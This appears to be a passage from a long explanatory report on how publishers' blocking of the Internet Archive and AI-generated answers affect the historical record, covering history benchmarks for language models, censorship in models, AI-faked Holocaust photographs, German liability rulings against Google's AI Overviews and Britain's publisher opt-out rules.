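Publishers object that the Wayback Machine gives away what they are trying to sell. A Times spokesperson told Nieman Lab that the archive offers "unfettered access to Times content", including to AI companies, without authorisation. According to the Internet Archive's guide to the dispute, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, called the Wayback Machine an amazing resource but said that anything the magazine puts there will reach the big AI companies and everyone building a smaller AI product.

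A publisher's robots.txt file covers only the publisher's own site, so an archive can undermine it. If the Times disallows OpenAI's crawler, that rule doesn't apply to an archive's copy of the same article. The designer and developer Nick Heer, quoted in Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), points out that neither AI companies nor the archive apply the original site's rules to the copies.

Robert Hahn, who runs licensing at the Guardian, worried most about the Internet Archive's APIs because AI companies look for large, well-organised collections of text. He considers the Wayback Machine "less risky", according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*. This explains why the Guardian restricted the archive's access without blocking it completely.

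Publishers also have money at stake. Deck and Tameez report that in July 2025 Alden ran an editorial in more than 60 of its daily papers calling on AI companies to get publishers' permission and pay them fairly. An AI company may pay less for articles it could get elsewhere for free. Alden's newspapers and the Times are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using their articles without permission.

None of the news publishers confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company had taken their articles from the Wayback Machine, and The Guardian acknowledged it was acting as a precaution. The lack of confirmed copying weakens the argument for a complete block, but publishers might not be able to detect copying, because the visits would appear in the archive's logs, not theirs. Reddit's complaint suggests the fear has some basis, though Reddit also had a financial interest in selling its posts.

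AI companies have trained models on Common Crawl, another public web archive, which offers its collection for bulk download. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a trade association asked Common Crawl to honor the opt-outs of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today. The Wayback Machine, by contrast, mainly shows people one page at a time.

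### The archive's reply

In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Graham calls the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded". He says the archive limits how fast anyone can request pages, filters traffic and watches for new kinds of scraping. It also works with the internet company Cloudflare to monitor automated visitors, and its terms restrict use of the collections to scholarship and research. Graham acknowledges that these defences could be better, which fits poorly with calling the concerns "unfounded". Stricter limits would also hinder some research, since a historian who needs 10,000 old pages can look a lot like a scraper.

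Supporters of the archive argue that blocking it won't stop AI companies. A company willing to break the archive's rules can also ignore the newspaper's robots.txt file and copy the articles directly. The argument is good when anyone can read the articles, but weaker when they are behind a paywall. If the archive has the full text and the newspaper's site shows non-subscribers only the first paragraph, the article is easier to copy from the archive.

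The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, compares the blocks to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. EFF (2026) argues that archiving is as lawful as search, because American courts allowed Google to copy whole books to make them searchable. The comparison with search is imperfect, since Google showed readers short extracts of those books and the Wayback Machine shows entire articles. Even if archiving is lawful, publishers don't have to allow the crawler on their sites.

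Michael Nelson, a computer scientist at Old Dominion University, sees the archives as "collateral damage" in a fight between publishers and AI companies. His description seems fair. The publishers have a real grievance, but the blocks mostly harm readers and researchers who had no part in the dispute.

### What a missing copy costs

Some of the best examples of the Wayback Machine's value involve police and government pages. The journalist Brishti Basu reported on misleading statements in a press release by the Vancouver police. The police then changed the release and accused her of falsifying information, but an archived copy proved that they had changed it. Glenn Kessler, the Washington Post's fact checker, used archived reports to check the Trump administration's claims about the aid agency USAID after the government had taken down the agency's website. The archive can still save such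 pages when newspapers block it from their own sites, so reporters could still do this kind of work.

The blocks make it harder to check the newspapers themselves. Editors correct and rewrite articles after publication, sometimes without a notice. If a newspaper's report on the pool first blamed the mayor and later blamed the engineer, only a copy someone else made before the change would prove it. Publishers can keep their own copies, but Fortune (2026) notes that a third party's copy is harder to tamper with and that people can use it to hold publishers to account for later changes.

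Local papers are more vulnerable because so many have closed. More than 2,100 American newspapers have shut down since 2004, according to Techdirt. Steve Rhodes, a former online editor of the San Francisco Bay Guardian, told Fight for the Future that the paper's web-only stories and columns now survive only in the Wayback Machine. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with few local papers, depends on archived articles from papers that have closed. If a newspaper chain blocks the archive from all its papers and later closes some of them, their web-only stories could be left with no public copy.

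Nobody can fully repair such a gap later. If USA Today Co. lifted its block in 2030, the archive could copy only the articles that were still online, with the wording they had then. It couldn't recover an article that a paper had deleted in 2027, or the first version of one that an editor had rewritten.

EFF warns that publishers who shut the archive out are "erasing the historical record". An article in today's Times is still on the newspaper's site, and the public loses it only if the Times later removes it or goes out of business. But independent evidence of the article's original wording is lost much sooner.

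The blocks could also distort the record left for the future. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, expects historians to have copies of random blogs and conspiracy sites from 2025 but not of the New York Times. No study seems to have tested this for the Wayback Machine, but it is plausible because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that reputable news sites are far more likely than misinformation sites to block AI crawlers.

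### Who else keeps the news?

Publishers keep their own archives, which subscribers can often search, but these have gaps too. Graham recalls a senior researcher at the Times telling him that the newspaper had found material in the Wayback Machine that it couldn't find in its own files. The journalist Karl Bode writes in Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) that website owners have deleted the vast majority of his work over several decades. The Internet Archive and two journalism organisations have begun teaching newsrooms to preserve their own work. They started with 33 outlets and hope to reach 300 by the end of 2027.

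Commercial newspaper databases such as LexisNexis and ProQuest are probably the best substitute for web archives for students and professional researchers. Universities and many public libraries pay for access, while other people need a subscription. These databases often hold an article's text without the page around it, and usually only one version, so they are little help in tracing edits. They also depend on agreements with publishers and may not include small papers or web-only stories.

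National libraries also save websites. In Britain and France, legal deposit laws let them copy the country's websites without asking each owner, but readers generally have to visit a reading room to see most of the copies. So a historian in Paris can probably still consult old pages from Le Monde. In the United States, where 93% of the sites on Nieman Lab's list are based, the Library of Congress saves only selected websites, which may not include a small-town paper.

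## What do AI answers do to knowledge of the past?

In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned users of its archives that chatbots were sending people to look for records that don't exist. The ICRC's *Important notice* mentions invented catalogue numbers, document descriptions and whole platforms. Two of the inventions were the Journal of International Relief and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository, according to Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*. Archival references are easy for a language model to imitate because they follow a fixed pattern, so an invented combination of archive name, box number and date can look as plausible as a real one.

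The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT writes 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Only some of these emails cite invented sources, so requests for nonexistent documents must make up less than 15% of the emailed questions. They still take up a lot of time. Sarah Falls, who runs the library's services for researchers, told Vergano that it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist than to prove that a published work doesn't.

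Publishers list books, libraries catalogue them and other authors cite them, so a librarian who finds no trace of a book can soon conclude that it doesn't exist. If the invented source is a journal article, she can open the journal at the stated page and find something else there. But an engineer's letter to a mayor may exist in a single copy, and archives often describe whole boxes instead of individual letters. A box labelled "Mayor's correspondence, 2010–2014" might contain it. To rule that out, an archivist would have to go through the box page by page, and even then someone might have filed the letter elsewhere. The library expects to limit how much time its staff spend on such checks.

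An invented reference can also make an archive look dishonest. If a chatbot tells the woman that the county holds a second letter about the swimming pool's roof, and the archivist can't produce it, she may suspect a cover-up. The ICRC tells readers that a missing record doesn't mean it is withholding information. The chatbots in the EBU's news test rarely declined to answer, though the ICRC's claim that chatbots always produce an answer is slightly too strong.

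Models have become better at naming published works. In January 2025 the historian Benjamin Breen wrote in Res Obscura's *The leading AI models are now good historians* that ChatGPT had invented sources a year earlier when he asked for further reading, but no longer did. The ICRC's warning came eleven months later, but both can be right, because far more texts mention a well-known book than a particular letter in an archive box.

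### How much history do the models know?

Early scores were poor. In 2024, *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* tested seven models on about 600 societies from the Neolithic period to the Industrial Revolution. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46% on multiple-choice questions where guessing would score 25%. Peter Turchin, one of the researchers, said that models were especially limited in judging societies outside North America and Western Europe, according to TUN's *Is AI Capable of Passing Ph.D.-Level History Tests?*

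Newer models do far better on school history. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the Polish school-leaving exams from 2023 to 2025, which contain 112 short questions and nine essay topics. Most of the short questions ask students to interpret a text, map, photograph or table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while the average student scored 44.1%.

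These two models did about equally well on Polish and world history. The other six scored between 2.3 and 10.8 percentage points lower on Polish history. All the models were nearly perfect on antiquity, and their scores varied most on the twentieth century, including communist Poland. Recent events can therefore be harder for a model than ancient ones if most writing about them is in one country's language. But the regional gap isn't universal. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), a small model called Velvet-14B answered 66% of trivia questions about Africa correctly and 59% of those about Europe.

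Many of the mistakes in the Polish exam involved the sources themselves. One question asked which of three quoted documents was the oldest. Half of the models failed it on all three attempts, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest total score. They recognised the documents but couldn't put them in order. On a similar question, six models judged the age of sources by their content rather than by who wrote them and when. Someone making the same mistake about the swimming pool might think a 2024 memoir about its opening in 1970 was older than a 2014 council report.

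The essay marks were less informative. When a topic required arguing against a statement, GPT-5.4 failed to do so two thirds of the time. Essays that took the wrong side scored only 0.01 points lower out of 15, so the marks seem to depend more on fluent writing than on historical judgement. The exam papers and official answers are also online and may have been in the models' training data.

Specialist questions are much harder. For *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had historians write 400 questions about the examinations that imperial China used to choose its officials for more than 1,300 years. The historians also listed about 27 criteria for a good answer to each question. Excluding a separate essay task, the best of 18 models scored 28 out of 100, and half scored below 15. Models also lost points for what they left out, so a score of 28 doesn't mean that most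 of the answer was false.

The models were weakest at reconciling conflicting accounts, where most met between 2% and 12% of the criteria. Only 97 of the test's 10,891 criteria concerned this skill, so the exact figures are uncertain. Another model marked the answers, and its scores correlated fairly well with those of historians (0.77). The leading models came close to historians in reasoning and essay writing, but were far worse at explaining terms and facts than historians who had reference books.

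*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five history tests and finds that scores fall sharply when questions cover global rather than Western history, require open answers rather than multiple choice, or can't have appeared in the models' training data. The Polish exam is a partial exception because the models did well despite its many open questions, so how specialised a question is may matter more than its format.

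All of these tests examined language models directly, not Google's AI Overviews, which can draw on web pages. Retrieved pages should help with well-documented events but may not help much with obscure ones. Gao and colleagues found that giving models retrieved documents raised scores less than telling the models to answer as professional historians, because the collections searched held few good texts on the subject.

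### Disputed and censored history

Some questions about the past are hard because a government or political movement promotes a false account of what happened. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 events with such false accounts from 45 countries and regions. They asked five small and medium-sized language models to write about each event in eleven formats, such as a news article or a museum label. Depending on the model, between 11% and 32% of the responses did not match the factual account.

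In 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals, and Soviet officials hid the disaster. When asked to write a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident that year, one model described a dam breach that had killed hundreds of people. The factual account doesn't mention a dam breach, but neither does the label repeat Soviet propaganda. Not every wrong answer in the test shows political influence.

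When the researchers explicitly asked for the false version, between 81% and 97% of responses failed to match the facts. This matters less for people with honest questions than for those who want to fill websites with propaganda, which AI answers may then use as a source. The percentages are rough because the three models that judged the responses often disagreed and no professional historians helped compile the events.

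State censorship has a clearer effect. Since 2023, China has required AI companies to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before they release a service that could influence public opinion. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from 2023 and 2025 with 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American ones at most 2.8%. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, and about 22% of its responses were completely inaccurate. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

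The study can't prove that regulation caused the gap, but the gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which makes it unlikely that the Chinese models were simply worse. Later models differ widely. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on true statements critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests about harmless claims but only 18% of those about the critical ones. For ten of the models, the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

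Censorship can also influence models made in other countries, because they learn from what censors allow people to publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found text from Chinese state media in training data. Training an open model on more of this text made its answers about China's leaders and institutions more positive. Commercial models also gave more positive answers about them in Chinese than in English. These experiments measured how favourable the answers were, so they don't show that the models got historical facts wrong.

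A refusal is probably the least harmful form of censorship for a reader who has other sources, because she can see that something is missing. She has no such warning if the answer falsely describes a dissident as a nuclear scientist.

### Holocaust memory and invented photographs

*The Mnemonic Paradox* (Makhortykh, 2026) reports that in a 2025 survey of 1,000 people each in the United States and Germany, 18.6% of American and 12.7% of German respondents had used chatbots to learn about the Holocaust. UNESCO warned in 2024 that generative AI could distort public understanding of the Holocaust.

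*High-Risk Memories?* (Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova, 2026) reports one of the more detailed tests, which in September 2023 put 74 questions about wartime atrocities in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Google Bard in three languages. Even the best combination of product and language matched the historians' account only about half the time. On general questions about the Holocaust, Bard and ChatGPT were right about 70% of the time in English, but all three products usually did worse on lesser-known events such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv. Google and Microsoft have since replaced Bard and Bing Chat, so the scores don't describe today's products, but the difference between famous and obscure events is consistent with newer history tests.

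Invented photographs are a more recent problem. In August 2026 a Facebook post told the story of Peter Kraus, a retired Australian doctor who survived the Holocaust as a child, with what looked like an old photograph of him aged eight. Summers reports in *Australian Holocaust survivors turned into AI clickbait* that AI had produced the picture. The post also gave the wrong year and country of birth and claimed that the Nazis had deported him to Auschwitz. His train was on its way there but changed route because a bridge had been bombed. "It is made up, but not totally," Kraus said. He was able to correct the post himself, but Olga Horak, another survivor whom the spammers used, died in 2024, so her grandson had to say that the girl in the picture wasn't her.

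*AI-Slop schreibt Geschichte* (Possin, 2026) examines 100 AI-made posts, mainly about the Neuengamme concentration camp near Hamburg. Facebook had labelled only 34% of the posts as AI-generated, and only 16% of the videos. Most told hopeful or heroic stories of liberation and solidarity. Possin deliberately looked for fakes, so the sample doesn't show how common they are. But such posts can give a false picture of the camps without denying the crimes, because someone who mostly sees rescues may come away with a much milder idea of what happened there.

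German memorials and archives published an open letter in January 2026 asking platforms to label such images and stop paying the accounts that post them. In October, Google's charitable arm and the German government announced €400,000 for software that lets archives prove where a digitised document came from and that nobody has altered it, according to Tachles' *Gegen Holocaustfälschungen*. The software will help someone who wants to check a photograph that an archive holds, but it won't do much for a Facebook user who never thinks of checking.

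People also damage genuine photographs while trying to improve them. In *Genealogists Warn that AI Image Generators Threaten Historical Records*, Myers describes a portrait of Margaret Thompson from around 1885. In September 2025 someone asked Google's image generator to remove spots and improve the contrast. It also changed her face and the neckline of her dress, and removed her brooch, which an earlier Photoshop edit had kept. A brooch can help a family identify a person or date a picture.

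An image generator fills in damaged areas of a picture with what is likely based on other pictures, so the result may be a sharp image of a face that nobody ever had. The Coalition for Responsible AI in Genealogy asks people to label such images, cite the original, describe the changes, and not use the new version as evidence of a time, place or identity. These rules are sensible, but a label can easily get lost when relatives copy a picture from one family tree to another, so keeping the original scan is the safer precaution.

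### The argument about "instant history"

Some historians worry about AI answers even when every sentence in them is correct. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’* (Finn and Khosrowi, 2025) examines chatbots that answer questions from an archive's own documents, such as the one at the Archives of the European Parliament. It argues that these tools make writing history seem like looking something up.

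A historian normally has to ask who wrote a document and why, which other documents survive, and where they disagree. Other people have already decided which documents to keep and, more recently, which to digitise. An archive chatbot adds another selection. The European Parliament's assistant reportedly uses at most ten documents for each answer, drawn from 75,000 checked files out of about 1.5 million. The user then reads a single fluent account. That account has been filtered at several stages, although one person who welcomed the tool online praised it for offering history without any filter.

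In her book *Artificial Historians*, Marnie Hughes-Warrington objects that AI systems don't show how they select and weigh their sources, so nobody can challenge the method, according to the publisher's summary, *The rise of ‘artificial historians’*. They also tend to give similar, conventional answers about world history. She invites historians to help build AI rather than reject it. Her claim that AI already produces most of the histories made each day is hard to test, and depends on whether a two-sentence answer counts as a history.

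Encyclopedias and textbooks, like AI answers, select and summarise. A school textbook may cover a war in two pages without footnotes, in wording that a ministry has approved. Few people checked the sources of a printed encyclopedia. It is therefore fair to compare an AI answer with the summary a reader would otherwise have used, not with months of work in an archive.

One clear disadvantage of AI answers is that they are less stable than encyclopedia entries. Google's AI Overviews change from one search to the next, so two readers may not have the same text to discuss. Everyone with the same edition of an encyclopedia reads the same entry, so a specialist who finds a mistake can report it and the next edition can correct it. However, a reader can ask a chatbot what the evidence is and whether historians disagree, which isn't possible with a textbook.

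Some evidence also counts against the claim that AI answers hide disagreement. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models in twelve languages about 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims. Only 4.6% of about 76,000 answers named one inventor without mentioning a rival or a dispute.

The language of the question still affected whom the models mentioned. Alexander Popov, whom Russians credit with inventing the radio, appeared in 85% of answers in Russian and about half of those in other languages. His better-known rival, Guglielmo Marconi, appeared in almost every answer in every language. People who ask in Russian or Italian may both learn that the invention is disputed, but those who ask in Italian are less likely to learn Popov's name.

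Many authors have described both sides of these famous disputes, so a model can repeat that two countries claim the invention of radio. It is much less likely to point out that a relevant document is missing. Suppose the county has digitised the council's minutes but not the swimming club's papers. An archive chatbot would explain the pool's closure from the council's side, and might not mention that the club's papers are still in boxes. The historians' argument is strongest in cases like this, though an ordinary search of the same digital archive would miss the papers too.

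In C²DH's *Artificial intelligence and history* (2026), the historian Frédéric Clavert is concerned that chatbots could write history that isn't good but is good enough to suit a party's ideology. Models readily write false versions of history on request, which supports his concern. Parties could always hire someone to write such texts, but a chatbot makes them much cheaper.

### Finding and reading documents

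An AI answer can lead a reader to a document or take its place. If a chatbot tells the woman that the engineer's letter is in box 14 of the mayor's correspondence, she can open the box and see whether the letter is there. If it tells her only that the council closed the pool because the roof was unsafe, she has less reason to look further and may never learn about the cheap repair. Makhortykh notes that software can guide people towards memorial institutions or away from them, depending on how developers design it.

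Many of the gains for historians come from software that helps them find or read documents. In Breen's examples, he gives the model the original source, such as a page from an unusual eighteenth-century medical text from Mexico. Willison (2025) points out that this is very different from asking a model to answer from what it learned in training. The historian can still check the model's reading against the page. Breen also insists that a reading list from a model doesn't replace doing the reading.

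Transcription may be the most useful gain, because nobody can search a handwritten letter by its words until someone transcribes it. A county archive that could never afford to transcribe its papers might now do so with software, and a search for "roof" could then find the engineer's letter even though no catalogue mentions it. Family historians already benefit. According to Myers, the nonprofit FamilySearch says AI helps people read difficult old records, combine information from several collections and translate foreign documents. Finn and Khosrowi acknowledge that an archive chatbot can also find documents on the same theme that share no keywords.

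How well this works depends on the material. *It Depends, But Now We Can Measure Why* compares general language models with specialised programs such as Transkribus on eleven collections, from fifteenth-century manuscripts to twentieth-century personnel cards, and finds no single best tool. Models can also "correct" a text while they copy it. In pre-revolutionary Russian documents, they may replace the old spelling with the modern one, which removes evidence a historian could use to date a text. A fluent transcription therefore needs checking against the image, at least where the exact wording matters.

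Many historians seem to think the benefits of AI outweigh its problems. At Clavert's research centre in Luxembourg, more than 90% of the 60 people who answered a survey used AI. But the centre specialises in digital history, so people there are probably keener on AI than those in most history departments.

Models might also help people read documents written in unsolved ciphers. For example, a historian could use a model to find a possible key to a coded letter to one of Napoleon's generals.

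AI is well suited to solving ciphers because other people can check the solution. If the message is long enough, a wrong key produces gibberish and the right one produces readable French from beginning to end, so it hardly matters how the model found the key. As with any other source, a historian still has to ask whether the person who wrote the decoded letter was telling the truth.

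## What could keep the record within reach?

Software that reads old handwriting helps a historian only if somebody has kept the letters and she can find them. Courts, regulators, search companies and libraries are trying to protect the record in different ways. Many of their measures date from 2026, so people have debated them much more than tested them.

### Liability for false answers

If a company can lose a lawsuit over a false AI answer, it has a reason to prevent such answers, and victims have a way to stop them. The most important case so far began in January 2026 and involves a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary GeraMond, which publishes books and magazines about technology and history.

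According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), Google's autocomplete suggested the German word for "scam" to people who typed the publisher's name. Those who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview that said the company did have a bad reputation, listed signs of fraud such as subscription traps, and advised readers what to do. It also connected the publishers with other, dubious companies. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first, a law firm's warning, didn't mention the publishers.

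The publishers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

In court, Google argued that it only displays other people's information automatically, so it should have to act only when someone reports an obvious violation. German courts apply this rule to ordinary search results because a search engine can't investigate every page it links to. Google also pointed to customers' complaints about the publishers on review sites.

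The Munich I Regional Court rejected the argument on 28 May 2026. It held that the Overview was Google's own statement because it evaluated the results in its own words and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have checked the text against those pages without contacting their owners. People can also use the web without Overviews, so a stricter rule wouldn't endanger search itself. And if Google weren't responsible for the invented connection, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, since no website had published it.

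Google also said that users know they shouldn't trust AI text blindly and can follow the links. The court compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page, where a false statement can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. It added that an Overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. This was an interim injunction, so the court did not award damages. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Google announced an appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

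Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's application against Google (LG Berlin II, 2026). The company had objected to AI text that named cheaper imitations of its products and linked to their sellers. The court held that Google was not using the trademarks to advertise anything of its own. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two cases, explains that the Berlin text closely followed the search results and had a link for each statement. The two decisions are compatible because they concern different laws and the Munich text went well beyond its sources.

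*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues for liability because it gives the public a way to demand accuracy. But nobody seems to have measured whether the Munich ruling has made Overviews more accurate. Techdirt objects that no company can guarantee correct AI answers, so Google might withdraw Overviews from Germany and chatbot companies might leave altogether. Google made a similar argument in Munich but gave the court no evidence for it. If Google did withdraw Overviews, Germans would still have the list of search results.

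A more serious limitation is that the Munich ruling protects reputations, not the factual record in general. A councillor could sue if an Overview falsely reported that he took a bribe to close the swimming pool, but probably nobody could sue if it only gave the wrong reason for the closure.

### Liability in the United States

The law is less settled in the United States. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online services from liability for what other people publish, but it is unclear how far it covers text that a company's own model writes. According to *Free speech in the age of AI*, an opinion article in Live Science, OpenAI has also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers ChatGPT. The article recommends that American courts follow the reasoning of the Munich court, which gave free speech little weight because it saw an Overview as the product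 of an algorithm and not as anyone's conviction.

In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters faced accusations of embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors and to the fact that the journalist hadn't believed the claim. The Munich court took almost the opposite view, that the chance to check an answer doesn't excuse its errors. However, it also noted that the Overview itself contained no warning that it might be unreliable.

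DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, lists other American cases in which people accuse chatbots' makers of practising medicine or law without a licence, or of harming users' mental health. It also describes a California law, AB 316, that bars companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, or that they could not have foreseen it. Air Canada tried a similar defence in a Canadian case after its chatbot promised a customer a discount. The airline argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

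### Letting sites refuse AI answers

Publishers that lose visits to AI answers have had little choice about whether those answers use their text. Until 2026, a site that wanted to keep its text out of Google's AI Overviews had to either limit the extracts shown in its ordinary search results as well or leave Google Search.

On 3 June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority issued its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which requires Google to let sites refuse the use of their pages as sources for AI answers or to train models, both in Search and in products such as the Gemini assistant. Within Search, a site can refuse for a single page or a whole directory, so a newspaper could withhold its investigations but let Google use its event listings. Google must not lower the ranking of a site that refuses. The rule applies to anyone who publishes on the web, so a county archive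 has the same rights as the BBC.

Google must also show publishers how users engage with their material in AI answers, and take reasonable steps to credit it clearly and accurately. The CMA wants readers to be able to check answers using these credits. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), a separate rule of 17 June, requires Google to rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including within its AI features.

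The controls for single pages need nine months to build, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights*, so they may not arrive until March 2027. Stan's *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (2026) reports that Google expected to launch some other controls in June 2026 and plans to offer them worldwide.

The European Commission began an antitrust investigation of Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode in 2025, partly because publishers had no way to refuse the use of their content. The investigation also covers Google's use of YouTube videos for AI training, according to *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS. The article suggests that the controls Google developed for Britain may help the company address the Commission's concerns. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a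 decision yet.

Many publishers told the CMA that the British rule didn't go far enough. Some wanted to opt out of AI Mode while staying in AI Overviews, which they may feel are too prominent to leave. Others wanted separate controls for training and for answers. The CMA has so far found no convincing case for finer controls, but it has to keep the rule under review.

Publishers' right to refuse may also make the answers worse. Reputable news sites already block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, and Gemini cites none of the large publishers that block it. If many of the same publishers now leave AI Overviews, Google will have to write more of its answers from the remaining sources, which in the swimming pool example might be a single forum thread.

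This isn't a good reason to force publishers to supply the answers, since a newspaper that can't pay its reporters will eventually stop being a source anyway. But the right to refuse works much better if Google also withholds weak answers. If it shows no Overview when the best sources have refused, the woman gets the ordinary result list with the newspaper's report still in it, whereas she may never scroll down to the report if Google writes an Overview from the forum thread.

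### Paying for sources

Payment could make up for the income that publishers lose when readers stay on Google. The CMA expects publishers to be in a stronger position to negotiate with Google if they have the right to refuse, because without it they have little to bargain with. If that isn't enough, the regulator may propose further measures to achieve what it calls "a fair exchange of value".

Some AI companies already pay large publishers. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. Such deals are not evidence that the money goes into reporting.

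Small papers are in a weaker position. A local paper may lose only a few hundred dollars a month to AI answers, and a licence for that amount might not cover the cost of negotiating it. Small papers could bargain as a group or sell through a shared marketplace. Some respondents told the CMA that finer controls would support such a marketplace. A publisher also has less power when others have reported the same facts, since Google can use their pages instead. The only newspaper in a small town may have an advantage here, but questions about the town are probably worth little to Google.

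Licensing can also work against preservation, because a publisher that sells access to its articles has more reason to block the Wayback Machine, as Reddit did. A licensing agreement could avoid this by requiring the publisher to let at least one archive save its pages. AI companies would have some reason to agree, because they also need reliable old pages.

### Links, silence and a page without AI

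Changes to the search page could help readers check answers without waiting for courts or regulators. Google tried this with the link previews it added in May 2026 and the clearer links that Budaraju announced on 15 October.

Google doesn't appear to have published data on whether these changes lead readers to open or check more sources. Few people clicked on links inside Overviews in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, but it ended before either change. More visible links could even do harm, since Li and Aral found that links made people trust an answer more even when the links were broken or invented. A useful test would show people some answers that contradict their sources and compare how many people notice the contradictions with the old links and with the new ones.

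Google could also check each claim against the linked pages and remove unsupported claims before showing the answer. Researchers already do this with language models after the fact, and the Munich court thought Google could do it too. In the data from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, removing unsupported claims would have cut about one claim in nine, whereas withholding every Overview with such a claim would have removed more than half of the Overviews. Removing single claims therefore seems more practical, except when the removed claim is the main point of the answer.

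This check would make billions of searches more expensive to run, and it would delete some true statements whose evidence is on a page the software didn't read. It also wouldn't catch a false claim that a source supports, such as the claim that Jake Paul won. Google would have to judge whether the source is reliable and show no answer when the only page is a joke or an anonymous post. Google already withholds some Overviews, but outsiders can't see how it sets the threshold.

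Search engines could offer a lasting setting that turns off AI answers for readers who don't want them. Google has offered a "Web" filter since 2024 that shows only links, but users have to select it for each search. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people without Overviews were just as satisfied with Google as people who had them, so such a setting probably wouldn't make its users less satisfied. The main objection is that few people change settings, so it would help researchers, schools and parents who already know they want it, but not the hurried reader who most needs to see the sources.

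### Saving pages without giving them away

None of these measures helps if the page is gone. Legal deposit laws prevent publishers from blocking preservation altogether. Britain extended its law to websites with the Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013. But each library can show a page to only one reader at a time in its reading rooms, and a publisher can ask the libraries to withhold material for up to three years if access would harm its business.

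These limits address the newspapers' main complaint about the Wayback Machine, because no AI company can copy millions of articles from a screen in a reading room. They also make the copies much less useful to the public. The woman in the small town might have to travel for hours to read a page about her own swimming pool. The British collection also misses many changes because its crawler visits most sites only about once a year. A national library can also fail, as when a cyberattack on the British Library in October 2023 took the UK Web Archive offline for more than a year.

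The United States has no equivalent law for the whole web, so the American papers that block the Internet Archive would have to agree to let it save their pages. One agreement would let the archive save every version of an article immediately but publish the copies only after a delay, for example two years. A newspaper would lose few sales, since most readers want recent news, and historians would get nearly everything they need. The Internet Archive says it works with publishers to balance preservation and access, but its guide to the dispute doesn't give the terms of any such agreement.

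A delay would hurt reporters most. More than 100 news articles a month cite or rely on material in the Wayback Machine, according to the Internet Archive. A reporter who suspects that a newspaper secretly changed last week's story can't wait two years to check. An agreement could let people see a particular page sooner if a librarian approves each request.

The archive already limits bulk copying, which lets it keep recent pages open to everyone. If it allowed each visitor one page every four seconds, a reader would hardly notice, but a scraper would need about 46 days to copy a million articles. A company could cut that to about 11 hours by spreading its requests over 100 internet addresses, unless the archive noticed the pattern.

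### Teaching readers to check

When professional fact-checkers reach an unfamiliar website, they leave it almost at once and search for what others have written about it, a habit called lateral reading. *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022) tested whether teenagers could learn this in six 50-minute lessons. The 271 students who took the lessons improved more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes.

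The habit works less well when reliable pages are scarce. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (2024), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues asked people to search for more information about recent news articles before judging them. Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles, especially when the search engine returned low-quality pages.

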